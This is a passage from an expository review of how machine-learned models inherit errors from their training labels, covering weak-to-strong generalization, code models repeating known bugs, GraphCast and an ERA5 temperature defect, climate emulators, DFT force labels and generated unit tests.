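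The students almost always outperformed their teachers. Burns and colleagues measured how much each student closed the gap between its teacher's performance and that of the same large model trained on correct labels. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

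The students did copy some mistakes. They often agreed with their teacher on noticeably more questions than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, they must share mistakes on at least 10%. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the training data once, apparently because it had begun to fit the teacher's errors. Stopping each student when its accuracy peaked recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

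Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suspected that this depends on how easy the mistakes are to imitate, and they tested the idea with artificial errors. In one version, they added random noise to correct labels. In another, the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, which let the student reproduce the teacher's mistakes perfectly. Students performed better when the errors were harder to imitate, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

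Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student having already learned the correct behaviour elsewhere. A large language model may have learned from other text what makes an argument valid, but it could not have learned one shop's shipping rule that way. Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may overstate how well students would learn from human teachers, since future models trained on human writing may imitate human errors easily.

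Later work offers competing explanations of why students do better than their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier theories by their assumptions. Some assume that the student can represent more than the teacher, some that stronger or different penalties on complexity restrain the student, and others that training stops before the student learns the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a theory in which the student succeeds because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training the student for too long.

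These explanations are compatible with a bound given in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025):

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how much the student disagrees with its teacher, and ε is a correction term. If the student copies its teacher exactly, the misfit is zero and the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which part of a teacher's error a student inherits in a simpler setting, where the student is linear in its training labels and minimises squared error. In their main case, the student inherits in full the part of the error it can represent and filters out the rest. For example, the checkout's squared error was 2.5, of which the model that was given rounded totals inherited 0.25 and filtered out 2.25.

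A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will learn. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also construct two situations with identical inputs and identical teacher labels in which the student should give opposite weights to its two teachers. Telling these situations apart requires some correct labels, however much unlabelled data is available. It is unclear how well these results carry over to large neural networks, because such networks are not linear in this sense.

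A teacher's errors can also follow a pattern. Photographs of cows usually have grass in the background and photographs of camels usually have sand, so a weak teacher may rely on the background and mislabel a cow on a beach. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed this situation mathematically and tested their analysis on image benchmarks. In their model, a student with enough teacher-labelled examples always beats its teacher if unusual cases are equally common in the teacher's own training data and in the data it labels. If the proportions differ, the student may not beat its teacher even with unlimited examples. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results.

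*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students of weak teachers still generally perform worse than models trained on correct labels. When the data change, wrong labels given with high confidence can destabilise the student's learning entirely. The paper proposes using a model's internal activations to learn which labels to trust.

### Known bugs in code models

Code models are a good test of the theory because they learn from programs that contain real bugs. They predict the next token (a symbol or fragment of a word) and usually minimise log loss, so they should repeat a bug about as often as programmers write it in similar places. Three studies tested this in much the same way. The researchers took programs that had once contained a bug, cut each one off just before the faulty line, and let a model continue. They compared the model's line with the original bug and with the programmer's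 fix.

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tested language models on 16,899 bugs from Java projects, each confined to a single statement. The largest version of Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early Copilot coding assistant, reproduced the bug in 4,452 cases and the fix in 2,267, a ratio of almost two to one. In the other 10,180 cases it wrote something else, and about 90% of a hand-checked sample of these outputs were wrong. Eight other models produced between 1.3 and 2.1 bugs for every fix. Programmers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI collected Codex's training data, so the researchers had expected any copies of this code in the training data to contain mostly the fixed versions.

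These figures show that where programmers made a mistake, Codex often made exactly the same one. They don't mean that two-thirds of Codex's code was faulty. Bugs of this kind occur about once in 1,600 lines, and the dataset contains only places where a programmer had already written the wrong line, so it leaves out those where the line that came naturally was correct. A model that imitates programmers should do badly on such a selection, much as a student would on an exam made up entirely of questions that classmates had got wrong.

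Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) asked in *Model See, Model Do?* whether models write these bugs because the bugs were in their training data. They searched for the buggy and fixed versions of the same 16,899 pairs in The Stack v2, a public collection of code that supplied training data for the models they tested. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%.

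StarCoder2, Mellum and SmolLM3 all wrote the bug considerably more often than the fix, even though fixes were more common in the training data. This held whether a model had seen the bug, the fix, both or neither. Having seen only the bug strengthened the preference, while having seen only the fix weakened it little. Memorised lines therefore explain only part of the result, since the models also favoured bugs that the search had not found in the collection. The most likely explanation for the rest is that the models learned habits that many programmers share, which can produce a common mistake in a new line.

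Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to each version, and here the fix did better. Its least probable token in each line usually had a higher probability than the bug's, and so did its most probable token, whatever the model had seen. Results on most other measures depended on which version the model had seen. StarCoder2-7B gave the fix a higher average token probability in 60% of pairs where it had seen only the fix, but in only 38% where it had seen only the bug.

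The researchers take the results for the least probable token as a sign that the model "knows" the fix is better, even though it often writes the bug. I would not read so much into them, because a fix can score higher on all these measures and still be the less likely output. Suppose a bug has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and its fix has four with a probability of 0.6 each. The fix has the higher minimum, maximum and average, but the probability of writing the whole line is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is 0.25 for the bug and about 0.13 for the fix. Fixes in this dataset tend to be longer than the bugs they replace. Measured by the least probable token, StarCoder2-7B also favoured the fix more often when it had seen only the bug (78% of pairs) than when it had seen only the fix (68%). Knowledge gained from seeing fixes should have produced the opposite pattern.

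The remaining study seems to disagree with the other two. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a well-known collection of real Java bugs. On average, a model wrote 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, counting lines that only resembled the fix or the bug. The paper reports that 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, although its detailed counts, added up across models, give about 40%. The share ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

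Counting only exact matches makes the disagreement larger. The seven models together reproduced slightly more fixes (495) than bugs (415). Differences between the models cannot be the main reason for the disagreement, because some of the same models appear in more than one study. The 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen wrote almost twice as many bugs as fixes in Jesse and colleagues' study, but slightly fewer bugs than fixes in Guo and colleagues' study. StarCoder2 favoured bugs on the single-statement dataset and, by a small margin, fixes on Defects4J.

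| Study | Model | Bugs used | Exact bugs | Exact fixes | Bugs per fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jesse and colleagues | Codex (largest) | Single-statement | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| Jesse and colleagues | CodeGen 350M | Single-statement | 3,709 | 1,911 | 1.94 |
| Guo and colleagues | CodeGen 350M | Defects4J | 26 | 30 | 0.87 |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Defects4J | 152 | 151 | 1.01 |
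| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | ConDefects | 117 | 212 | 0.55 |

The choice of bugs probably matters more. Defects4J has been public since 2014, and *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) found that models were more familiar with its fixed files than with those of any other bug collection tested. A larger version of CodeGen correctly predicted 82% of five-token sequences from those files, 34 percentage points more than from new projects. Memorised fixes would raise the number of exact fixes in Guo's results. Ramos and colleagues tested only the fixed files, so the study does not show whether the models had also memorised the bugs.

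GPT-4o's results suggest that it had seen the older bugs in training. When Guo and colleagues gave it newer bugs from the ConDefects collection, which were less likely to be in its training data, the share of its buggy lines that were exact copies fell from 83% to 21%. The two collections may differ in other ways, so age may not explain the whole drop.

The scoring also pulls Guo's overall result towards one to one. A line that matches neither version counts as buggy if its text is closer to the bug than to the fix. The two versions often differ by only a few characters, so a line that is wrong for an unrelated reason can be classed as either buggy or fixed almost by chance. Human judges agreed with the scoring in 84% of cases overall, but in only 74% of cases involving lines close to the fix.

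I think the three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. All of them found models reproducing known bugs word for word, and the ratio of bugs to fixes depends heavily on which bugs the researchers chose. It's still unclear how much a better model would help. Among the CodeGen models that Jesse and colleagues tested, the ratio fell from 1.94 to 1.30 as size increased, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw little difference between small and large versions of StarCoder2. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds a similar split in the wider literature, with some studies stressing model size and others training data. The newest models in the three studies date from 2025, so the ratios may not hold for the much stronger models programmers use now.

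Guo and colleagues combined the seven models' answers by voting, choosing the line most similar to all the others, but about half of the chosen lines they could classify were still buggy. Voting removes mistakes that differ between models but keeps those that most of the models share.

Adding information about the intended behaviour worked better. Jesse and colleagues inserted a machine-written comment before the missing line, and the largest Codex model then wrote 5,149 fixes and 5,329 bugs, or about one bug per fix. But the program that wrote the comments used the fixed line as input, so the comments revealed part of the answer. When the program used the buggy line instead, Codex still improved, to about 1.6 bugs per fix, but all seven CodeGen and PolyCoder models produced more bugs per fix than with no comment.

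## What happens when the training data come from another program?

Scientists often have a program that gives good answers but runs too slowly. One remedy is to run it for a while, save the output, and train a model to predict that output. This model is an *emulator*, and the program or dataset it learned from is its *parent*. An emulator can be much faster than its parent. *Insights into CO dimerization at electrified Cu interfaces* (Sahoo, Maraschin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its model simulated a reaction on a copper surface about a million times faster than the kind of quantum-mechanical program it had learned from.

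The program that generates an emulator's training data gets far more scrutiny than a shop's checkout software, but its output is used for training in the same way. Emulators are easier to study than code models because researchers know exactly which program produced each emulator's training data and can sometimes correct or replace that program.

### False warm mornings in Ethiopia

Weather stations are too sparse to cover the globe, so meteorologists fill the gaps in the record of past weather with a *reanalysis*. They run a forecasting program over the past and keep correcting its short forecasts with observations made at the time. The best-known reanalysis, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives hourly values for the whole world from 1950 onwards, on a grid with points about 31 km apart. Most of those values describe places where nobody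 took a reading, so they come from the program and can contain errors caused by its bugs.

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as input. Its training minimised squared error, with the temperature two metres above the ground given as much weight as the temperatures at 37 higher levels combined. A defect in ERA5's near-surface temperature was therefore unusually likely to affect the model.

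Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, set out to study GraphCast's mistakes, not ERA5's. They started the model from ERA5 every six hours through 2014, 2015 and 2016, and subtracted ERA5's temperature from each six-hour forecast. A search for recurring patterns in the differences pointed to the Ethiopian Highlands. On about 7% of dates, at 06:00 UTC, GraphCast was up to 5 K colder than ERA5 across an area about 1,000 km wide. (A difference of 1 K is the same as a difference of 1 °C.)

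ERA5's temperature jumped from day to day, while the temperature in GraphCast's forecasts and in ECMWF's own physics-based forecasts changed smoothly. Both kinds of forecast might have missed some brief but real weather event, so the researchers checked whether clouds, rain, humidity, evaporation and radiation differed between the days with jumps and other days. They found no significant difference, and neither the ground temperature nor the temperature of the air higher up had jumped. They concluded that the fault was in ERA5.

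The co-authors from ECMWF then found the cause. ERA5 calculates near-surface temperature in a separate procedure, which works roughly like this:

1. The program takes a forecast for the hour in question and works out the temperature it implies at each weather station, allowing for altitude.
2. It compares this with the station's reading. If the station has no valid reading for that hour, the program uses the nearest one within three hours, and it prefers the later one if two are equally near.
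3. It rejects any reading that differs from the forecast by more than 7.5 °C.
4. It corrects the temperature at each point on the map by a weighted sum of the differences at the 50 nearest stations.

A group of Ethiopian stations often send no reading at 06:00 UTC (9 a.m. local time) and report at 09:00 UTC (noon) instead. Many readings from 03:00 UTC are also available, but the program uses the later ones, so it compares a noon temperature with a 9 a.m. forecast. Mornings in the highlands warm up quickly, so the noon reading is always higher than the forecast.

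On most days the difference is above 7.5 °C and the program rejects the reading, as it does when the air warms by 9 °C between nine and noon. But if the air warms by only 7 °C, the program accepts the reading and treats its forecast as too cold. The region has only 20 to 30 usable readings in an area of about 700 by 700 km, so a few bad ones can raise the temperatures across the whole map. These errors never cancel, because favouring later readings makes all of them too warm.

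This is an intermittent defect in a working scientific program. At 06:00 UTC it affected 8.0% of dates in 1980, 0.5% in 2000, 2.7% in 2010 and 7.2% in 2014–16. It was rare at other times of day.

GraphCast exposed the defect because it did not reproduce the jumps, even though it had trained on those dates. A jump depends on which stations report late and whether their readings fall under the limit, and the weather six hours earlier does little to predict either. If the model had predicted the jumps, it would have matched ERA5 and the researchers would have seen nothing odd.

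GraphCast seems to have learned a more persistent error from ERA5. In *GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations*, Guk (2026) compared measured monthly average winds at four stations with both ERA5 and GraphCast. ERA5 differed substantially from the measurements at all four, while GraphCast stayed close to ERA5. At three stations GraphCast was further from the measurements than ERA5. Four stations are too few to settle much, and Guk presents the result as preliminary, but it is what one would expect of an error that is always present. Guk needed the station measurements to find the error, because comparing GraphCast with ERA5 alone would not have revealed it.

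### Did GraphCast ignore the defect?

Christensen and colleagues conclude that GraphCast "largely ignored" the false jumps. They had suspected that it might hedge by predicting slightly warm temperatures every day to allow for the occasional jump. Training on squared error encourages this, as the formula *c* + *pd* in the previous section shows. With a jump of about 3 K on 7% of days, a model that cannot tell which days are affected should predict about 0.07 × 3 = 0.21 K too warm every day.

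The researchers tested for hedging by leaving out the affected days. On the remaining days, GraphCast's 06:00 forecasts for the region were on average 0.14 K warmer than ERA5. To see whether this was unusual, they drew a million boxes of the same size in degrees at random around the globe, kept the roughly 186,000 that contained only land, and calculated GraphCast's average error in each. The Ethiopian box was at the 98.8th percentile, 2.46 standard deviations above the mean, so its warm bias was significant at the usual 5% level.

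The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because other parts of Africa had biases of similar size. A *cold* bias of 0.14 K would have been at the 9.3rd percentile, so a bias of this size is unremarkable if its direction doesn't matter. The boxes also overlap heavily. The world's land has room for only a few hundred separate boxes, and 1.2% of those is about four.

But if the bias is real, it is two-thirds of what full hedging predicts, which is hard to square with "largely ignored". Two adjustments bring the figures closer still:

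- GraphCast's forecasts at this hour are slightly too cold over land in general. If the biases roughly follow a bell curve, the two percentiles imply an average of about −0.04 K, which would make the Ethiopian region about 0.18 K warmer than typical land.
- The rate of 7% comes from 2014–16, but GraphCast learned from a much longer period. The five rates that Christensen and colleagues report, for four single years and for 2014–16, average 4.4%. At that rate, full hedging would produce a bias of only 0.13 K.

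GraphCast's failure to reproduce the jumps is not evidence against hedging either. Even a fully hedged forecast would be about 2.8 K colder than ERA5 on the affected days, and the maps would look much the same.

The researchers note that the jumps are not purely random, since they are more likely on days when the temperature varies less. They take this as a hint that GraphCast detected that the false values were inconsistent with the rest of the atmosphere. It might equally have learned to hedge slightly more between true and false values on those days. Comparing its bias on days when jumps are more likely and less likely would help to distinguish these explanations. Training the same model on a corrected ERA5 would be a better test, because any bias caused by the defect should then disappear.

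There is better evidence that GraphCast ignores the defect when it appears in the *input*. When the researchers started forecasts from a 06:00 state with false warmth, the forecasts for 12:00 were on average 0.15 K too cold, compared with 0.045 K too cold without it. An error of about 3 K in the starting state therefore changed the result by only about 0.1 K, and in the opposite direction. The training data can explain this. False jumps are very rare in ERA5 at 12:00, so a model that carried the warmth forward from 06:00 would have scored badly. GraphCast had correct answers to learn from at 12:00, unlike at 06:00.

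ECMWF gives ERA5 users some warning of errors by also producing ten lower-resolution versions of the reanalysis. Where these versions disagree, the record is less certain. At Addis Ababa, the days with the largest errors had a typical error of 3.0 K, but the spread among the versions was only 0.51 K on those days, compared with about 0.45 K on others. The spread mainly reflects random uncertainty, so it is a poor guide to a fault that all the versions share. Christensen and colleagues still recommend using the spread to give doubtful values less weight in training. They also suggest fixing the cause by comparing each reading with a forecast for the time when the station took it.

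The defect also affects scores until someone fixes it. The first phase of AIMIP, an international comparison of AI climate models, requires participants to train only on ERA5 and then evaluates them against ERA5. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) calls ERA5 the "reference ground truth" and acknowledges that it has well-known imperfections, for example in surface rainfall. Using one dataset makes the comparison between models fair. But where ERA5 is wrong, a model that reproduces the error scores better than one that gives the correct value, as with the shop's logs.

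### Swapping the parent of a climate emulator

Climate emulators run for decades of simulated time, and users care about their statistics, such as how often a region gets very hot. When those statistics are wrong, the emulator may have introduced the error itself or copied it from the climate model that produced its training data. Improving the emulator can fix an error it introduced, but a copied error requires a better climate model.

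To separate the parent's effects from those of the emulator's design, Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, compared two versions of the Allen Institute for AI's ACE2 emulator that had different parents, or sources of training data. One learned from ERA5 and the other from SHiELD, a physics-based model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. Both versions had the same architecture and squared-error loss, and their training data covered nearly the same years. Zhang also included a newer emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, which learned from SHiELD by a different method.

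Zhang ran each emulator ten times over 1880–2020, with the same sea temperatures, and compared the results with ERA5. Errors that the parent shares count as *inherited*, and the rest count as *created*. For comparison, a second SHiELD run shows how much two runs of the same program differ by chance, and CAM6, an unrelated physics-based model, shows how much two programs resemble each other when neither has learned from the other.

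SHiELD exaggerates hot extremes in summer and understates cold extremes in winter. The hottest 1% of summer days over land are at least 6.9 K warmer than usual for the date in ERA5, but at least about 7.8 K warmer in SHiELD, a threshold 13% higher. The coldest 1% of winter days are at least 13.5 K below normal in ERA5, but only about 11.1 K below in SHiELD. Both emulators trained on SHiELD have these errors, while the one trained on ERA5 largely avoids them.

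| Model | Parent | Summer hot extreme, compared with ERA5 | Winter cold extreme, compared with ERA5 | Regional distance from SHiELD (summer / winter) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHiELD | none | +13.0% | −17.9% | 0.18 K / 0.29 K (between two runs) |
| ACE2-SHiELD | SHiELD | +9.4% | −17.0% | 0.56 K / 0.38 K |
| ACE2S-SHiELD+ | SHiELD | +10.4% | −21.0% | 0.37 K / 0.69 K |
| ACE2-ERA5 | ERA5 | +1.5% | +3.7% | 1.30 K / 2.41 K |
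| CAM6 | none | +2.5% | −6.6% | 1.19 K / 1.69 K |

The last column compares the same extremes across 16 land regions. The emulators trained on SHiELD are much closer to it than CAM6 is, so they have copied its particular regional pattern and not just errors that climate models tend to share. Part of the gap for ACE2-ERA5 and CAM6 may exist because SHiELD's own runs used a different sea temperature dataset.

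Over the whole year, the spread of SHiELD's daily temperatures is only 4% smaller than ERA5's, because a summer spread that is 12% too large mostly offsets a winter spread that is 11% too small. Someone who checked only annual figures would miss these seasonal errors and think both SHiELD and its emulator were nearly right.

Counts of hot days show how closely an emulator can copy its parent. Zhang counted days with an average temperature above fixed thresholds in 2001–2010, a decade that neither of the two matched emulators had trained on. SHiELD had 1.2 times as many days above 25 °C as ERA5, the reference record, and 3.2 times as many above 35 °C. At every threshold, ACE2-SHiELD's count was within about 3% of SHiELD's, and ACE2-ERA5's was within 3% of ERA5's. A developer who tested ACE2-SHiELD only against SHiELD would find it almost perfect, even though it produced about three times as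 many days above 35 °C as ERA5.

Most of the excess comes from a steady bias in SHiELD's average climate. When Zhang added ERA5's day-to-day variations to SHiELD's average seasonal cycle, the combination reproduced 88% to 109% of the extra hot days. Adding SHiELD's variations to ERA5's cycle reproduced at most 14%. SHiELD's land is 0.96 K too warm on average, but warming ERA5 by that amount everywhere produced only 26% of the extra days above 35 °C, because SHiELD's bias is largest in places that are already hot. The emulator unsurprisingly copied this bias, since it is a systematic defect.

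### What the emulators lost

Land temperatures also have a shorter "memory" in the ACE2 emulators than in the data they were trained on. After rain, damp soil keeps evaporating water and cooling the air for weeks, so conditions on land depend on earlier rain. One measure of this memory is how strongly a day's temperature correlates with the temperature a given number of days later. In summer, the correlation fell below 0.1 within 8 days in the emulators, compared with 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5. Sea temperatures cannot explain the difference, because CAM6 used the same ones as the emulators and showed no significant summer loss of memory relative to SHiELD.

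The emulators reproduced their parents' memory of rain less well. Zhang correlated evaporation with rainfall two to four weeks earlier and found that the emulators kept only 17% to 23% of their parents' summer correlation. In both parents, this correlation almost vanished once Zhang accounted for the amount of water in the soil. None of the ACE2 emulators has a variable for soil water, so they have nowhere to store this information. The missing variable prevents an emulator from copying something its parent gets right, unlike the missing server number in the shop's log, which hid a fault from the model.

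The lack of a soil variable may not explain the loss of temperature memory. NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid of physics and machine learning, also lacks one, but it appeared to keep most of ERA5's temperature memory in summer. That result depends on how one removes the long-term warming trend, and Zhang regards it as likely but not established. NeuralGCM lost most of the memory of rain, however. The emulators also made smaller errors of their own. In summer, for instance, both matched ACE2 emulators produced rare, large departures from normal more often than their parents did.

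Zhang's method cannot detect errors that ACE2-ERA5 inherits from its parent, because that parent, ERA5, is also the standard of accuracy. If ACE2-ERA5 copied a fault in ERA5, the comparison would count this as accuracy. Zhang notes the related difficulty that ERA5's land-surface values are themselves the output of a land model.

### Is a biased emulator still useful?

Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025) argue in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* that bias in a climate model is not a good reason to dismiss an emulator trained on it. New emissions scenarios appear years before research groups can finish full simulations of them. In the meantime, people can use an emulator, which is meant to reproduce the statistics the climate model would have produced. Climate models have made useful predictions despite their flaws, and their users already correct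 for known biases and compare several models. They can do the same with an emulator's output. Developers can also train the same kind of emulator on a better climate model when one becomes available, or adjust an existing emulator using observations.

This is a good defence as long as the parent's errors are known and the emulator copies them accurately. Anyone using ACE2-SHiELD to count days above 35 °C could apply a correction developed for SHiELD, and Zhang says that such counts need one. But that correction would not restore the memory of rain, which SHiELD has and ACE2-SHiELD lacks, so an emulator can also need a correction for errors that its parent doesn't make.

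The defence also depends on users remembering where the output came from. Bouabid and colleagues' emulator predicts that the Amazon will become drier, as its parent does. They note that part of this drying may reflect a known bias in the parent, which produces too little rain over tropical land. A farmer or planner who received only the emulator's map could not tell that this bias might have affected it. Any bias it copied is an error if the emulator is meant to predict rain, but not if it is meant to predict what the parent would produce.

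### Forces that do not add up

In climate science, the right answer is often uncertain. Chemistry offers a cleaner case, because researchers can recompute some of the answers more carefully.

To simulate how a molecule moves, chemists need the force on each of its atoms. They usually calculate it with *density functional theory* (DFT), a method that works out the energy of a group of atoms from the density of their electrons in space. Because DFT is slow, chemists train a model, a *machine-learned interatomic potential*, to predict the forces from the results of DFT calculations on a large collection of structures.

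The labels can be wrong in two ways. DFT relies on an approximate formula, the *functional*, for part of the electrons' energy, and different functionals give different forces. The program may also solve the chosen equations imprecisely. Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025) examined only the second kind of error in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* For that kind, the intended behaviour is clearly an accurate solution of the equations that the dataset's makers chose.

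Kuryla and colleagues first checked whether the forces on the atoms of an isolated molecule added up to zero. They must, because otherwise the molecule would start to accelerate with nothing pushing it. If the sum, called the *net force*, isn't zero, at least one of the forces is wrong. Several widely used datasets failed this check. In one part of the ANI-1x dataset, only 0.1% of the structures were below the researchers' threshold of 1 meV/Å per atom (millielectronvolts per ångström, a unit of force suited to atoms). The dataset's makers had computed that part with a more detailed description of the electrons to get better training data. In the part computed with a simpler description, the forces added up to almost exactly zero.

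The net force shows that the forces contain errors, but not how large the errors are. To measure them, the researchers recomputed the forces for 1,000 random structures from each of four datasets, using the same functional and the same description of the electrons but much stricter numerical settings.

| Dataset | Structures below the net-force threshold | Root-mean-square difference from recomputed forces |
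| --- | --- | --- |
| ANI-1x (more detailed part) | 0.1% | 33.2 meV/Å |
| Transition1x | 60.8% | 26.9 meV/Å |
| AIMNet2 | 42.8% | 4.8 meV/Å |
| SPICE | 98.6% | 1.7 meV/Å |

The best general-purpose models have reported errors as low as 10 meV/Å, so the labels in two of these datasets are less accurate than the models that chemists hope to train. Most of the forces in ANI-1x are affected. A few extreme structures cause most of the difference in Transition1x, where it falls to 4.0 meV/Å without them.

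Kuryla and colleagues traced the errors to ordinary shortcuts for saving computing time:

- **An approximation for the electrons' interactions.** Older versions of ORCA, a popular DFT program, used a fast method called RIJCOSX that produced net forces. Turning it off removed them.
- **Coarse grids.** DFT programs evaluate some quantities at a finite set of points around each atom. Switching from the strictest grid to the default one usually changed the forces by 1 to 3 meV/Å, but a single structure in the SPICE sample raised that sample's difference from 1.3 to 30.1 meV/Å.
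- **Stopping too early.** A DFT program repeats its calculation until the energy barely changes. In one part of OMAT24, a dataset of materials, the stopping rule was too loose and 65% of the structures exceeded the threshold. With a stricter rule, the net force on one example fell from 14.9 to 0.2 meV/Å.

Some of these errors follow a pattern that a model could learn. In SPICE, the large errors often occur in molecules that contain bromine or iodine. Other errors may vary so irregularly from structure to structure that a model averages them out.

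### When the test data have the same defect

Developers usually test a model on structures they kept out of training, but the same program computed the forces for those structures too. Let *e* be the error in a recorded force and *m* the error in the model's prediction, both measured from the accurate value. The test compares the prediction with the record, so it measures *m* − *e*, and the average squared difference is

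mean(*m*²) + mean(*e*²) − 2 mean(*me*)

If the two errors are unrelated, the last term is zero and the model looks worse than it is. Suppose a model's true error is 10 meV/Å. Its measured error would be about 11.1 against labels with an error of 4.8, and about 34.7 against labels with an error of 33.2. Even a perfect model would have a measured error of 33.2 against the second set of labels.

If the model has copied the errors in its labels, the last term is positive and the model can look more accurate than it is. A second model whose only fault is that it reproduces 80% of each label's error would have a true error of 26.6 meV/Å but a test error of 6.6, so it would easily beat the first model on the test despite being much less accurate. No model can have a test error below 33.2 against such labels unless it has reproduced some of their errors.

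Real models fall between these extremes, and some are more accurate than their labels. *Application-specific machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) describes models trained on 10,000 structures at each of six levels of DFT precision. Models trained on less precise data generally had lower errors against the most precise test data than against test data at their own level of precision. They had partly corrected the imprecision in their training data, so a conventional test at that same level would have understated their accuracy.

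Sahoo and colleagues found something similar while building Open Catalyst 2025, a dataset of more than seven million DFT calculations. To save time, they computed the training forces with a looser stopping rule than the test forces. To their surprise, models trained on the looser forces could predict the stricter ones. This is good evidence that a model can average away errors from stopping early, but it does not show that a model would average away every numerical error, particularly one tied to a certain element.

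The researchers tested the model on separate data produced with a stricter rule than the training data, so they could tell whether it had ignored the errors from the loose rule or learned them. Both sets used the same functional, however, so any error in the functional affected both.

### Why zero net force does not prove the forces right

A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 force components, one for each atom in each of three directions. The net force has only three components, each a sum over all the atoms. If one atom's force is 5 meV/Å too high and another's is 5 meV/Å too low in the same direction, the sum is still correct. A program can also make the net force zero by subtracting the average force from every atom, but this may not correct any of the individual forces.

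Kuryla and colleagues observed this kind of cancellation. In version 6.0.1 of ORCA, the RIJCOSX approximation no longer produces a noticeable net force, but individual forces still differ by up to several meV/Å from those computed without it. OMol25, a dataset of 100 million calculations, was computed with version 6 using this approximation, and its net forces are zero to within numerical precision. Its forces may well be good, since the approximation changed the forces by less than 1 meV/Å on average in three of the four samples and by 2.2 meV/Å in the fourth. The net force would be zero either way, so the evidence that the forces are good comes from recomputing them.

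The check is still useful for finding bad data. In Open Catalyst 2025, structures with larger net forces had larger errors, and Sahoo and colleagues removed those with net forces above 1,000 meV/Å. For an average structure of 144 atoms, that is about 7 meV/Å per atom, a looser limit than Kuryla and colleagues' threshold. Structures above that threshold are likely to have significant errors, but many below it also had force errors of more than 1 meV/Å.

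*Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports net forces for all 164,600 structures in its data and treats a value below 1 meV/Å per atom as a sign of well-converged forces. It concludes that the kind of numerical noise Kuryla and colleagues documented does not affect its labels, and that inconsistent labels cannot explain why models do worse on unfamiliar molecules. Both conclusions may be true, but small net forces alone cannot establish them. Recomputing a sample of the forces with stricter settings would be a more direct test.

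## Do tests written by language models check what code should do or what it does?

An emulator is meant to imitate another program, but people usually generate tests to find out whether a program works. A test that merely agrees with the program is therefore much less useful to them. Many test generators still take their expected values from the code they are testing, as the shop's tool did when it recorded a charge of 5 for an order of 50.

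A *unit test* checks one small piece of code, such as a function. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two parts. The *prefix* sets up the inputs and calls the code, and the *oracle*, usually one or more *assertions*, states what the result should be. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the prefix might call it with 3 and 7, and the assertion would state that the result is 7. A tool can find prefixes by trial and error, because running the code shows which lines each one reaches. Assertions are harder because the tool needs a source for the correct result.

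### From recording outputs to repairing tests

EvoSuite, the Java generator, searches for prefixes with an evolutionary process. It scores tests by how much of the code they run, then repeatedly alters and combines the best ones. Randoop, another Java tool, makes random calls and uses their results to guide later ones. Both then record what the code returned as the expected value. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, point out that this assumes the current code is correct. Such tools can still catch crashes, and Randoop also checks general rules about how the code's interface should behave, but neither could detect that the shop's checkout charges the wrong amount.

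Language models could in principle do better, because they can use names, comments and documentation. If the shop's function had the comment "free from 50", a model could assert a charge of 0 for an order of 50, even though the code returns 5.

A language-model tool typically gives the model some code and asks for tests. It compiles and runs them, sends any error messages back to the model, and lets the model try again. Chu and colleagues reviewed 178 publications on such tools, up to July 2026. They found that this loop helps produce tests that run, but that ensuring the expected values are correct remains an open problem. Many tools then keep only the tests that pass.

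### Why keeping only passing tests hides faults

The table shows four tests that a model might write for the shop's faulty checkout, one for each class that Charoosaei and colleagues use. They call a test *weak* if it passes on both the faulty and the fixed code, and *invalid* if it fails on both.

| Assertion | Faulty code | Fixed code | Class | Does the tool keep it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
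| An order of 50 pays 5 | passes | fails | fault-enforcing | yes |
| An order of 50 pays 0 | fails | passes | fault-revealing | no |
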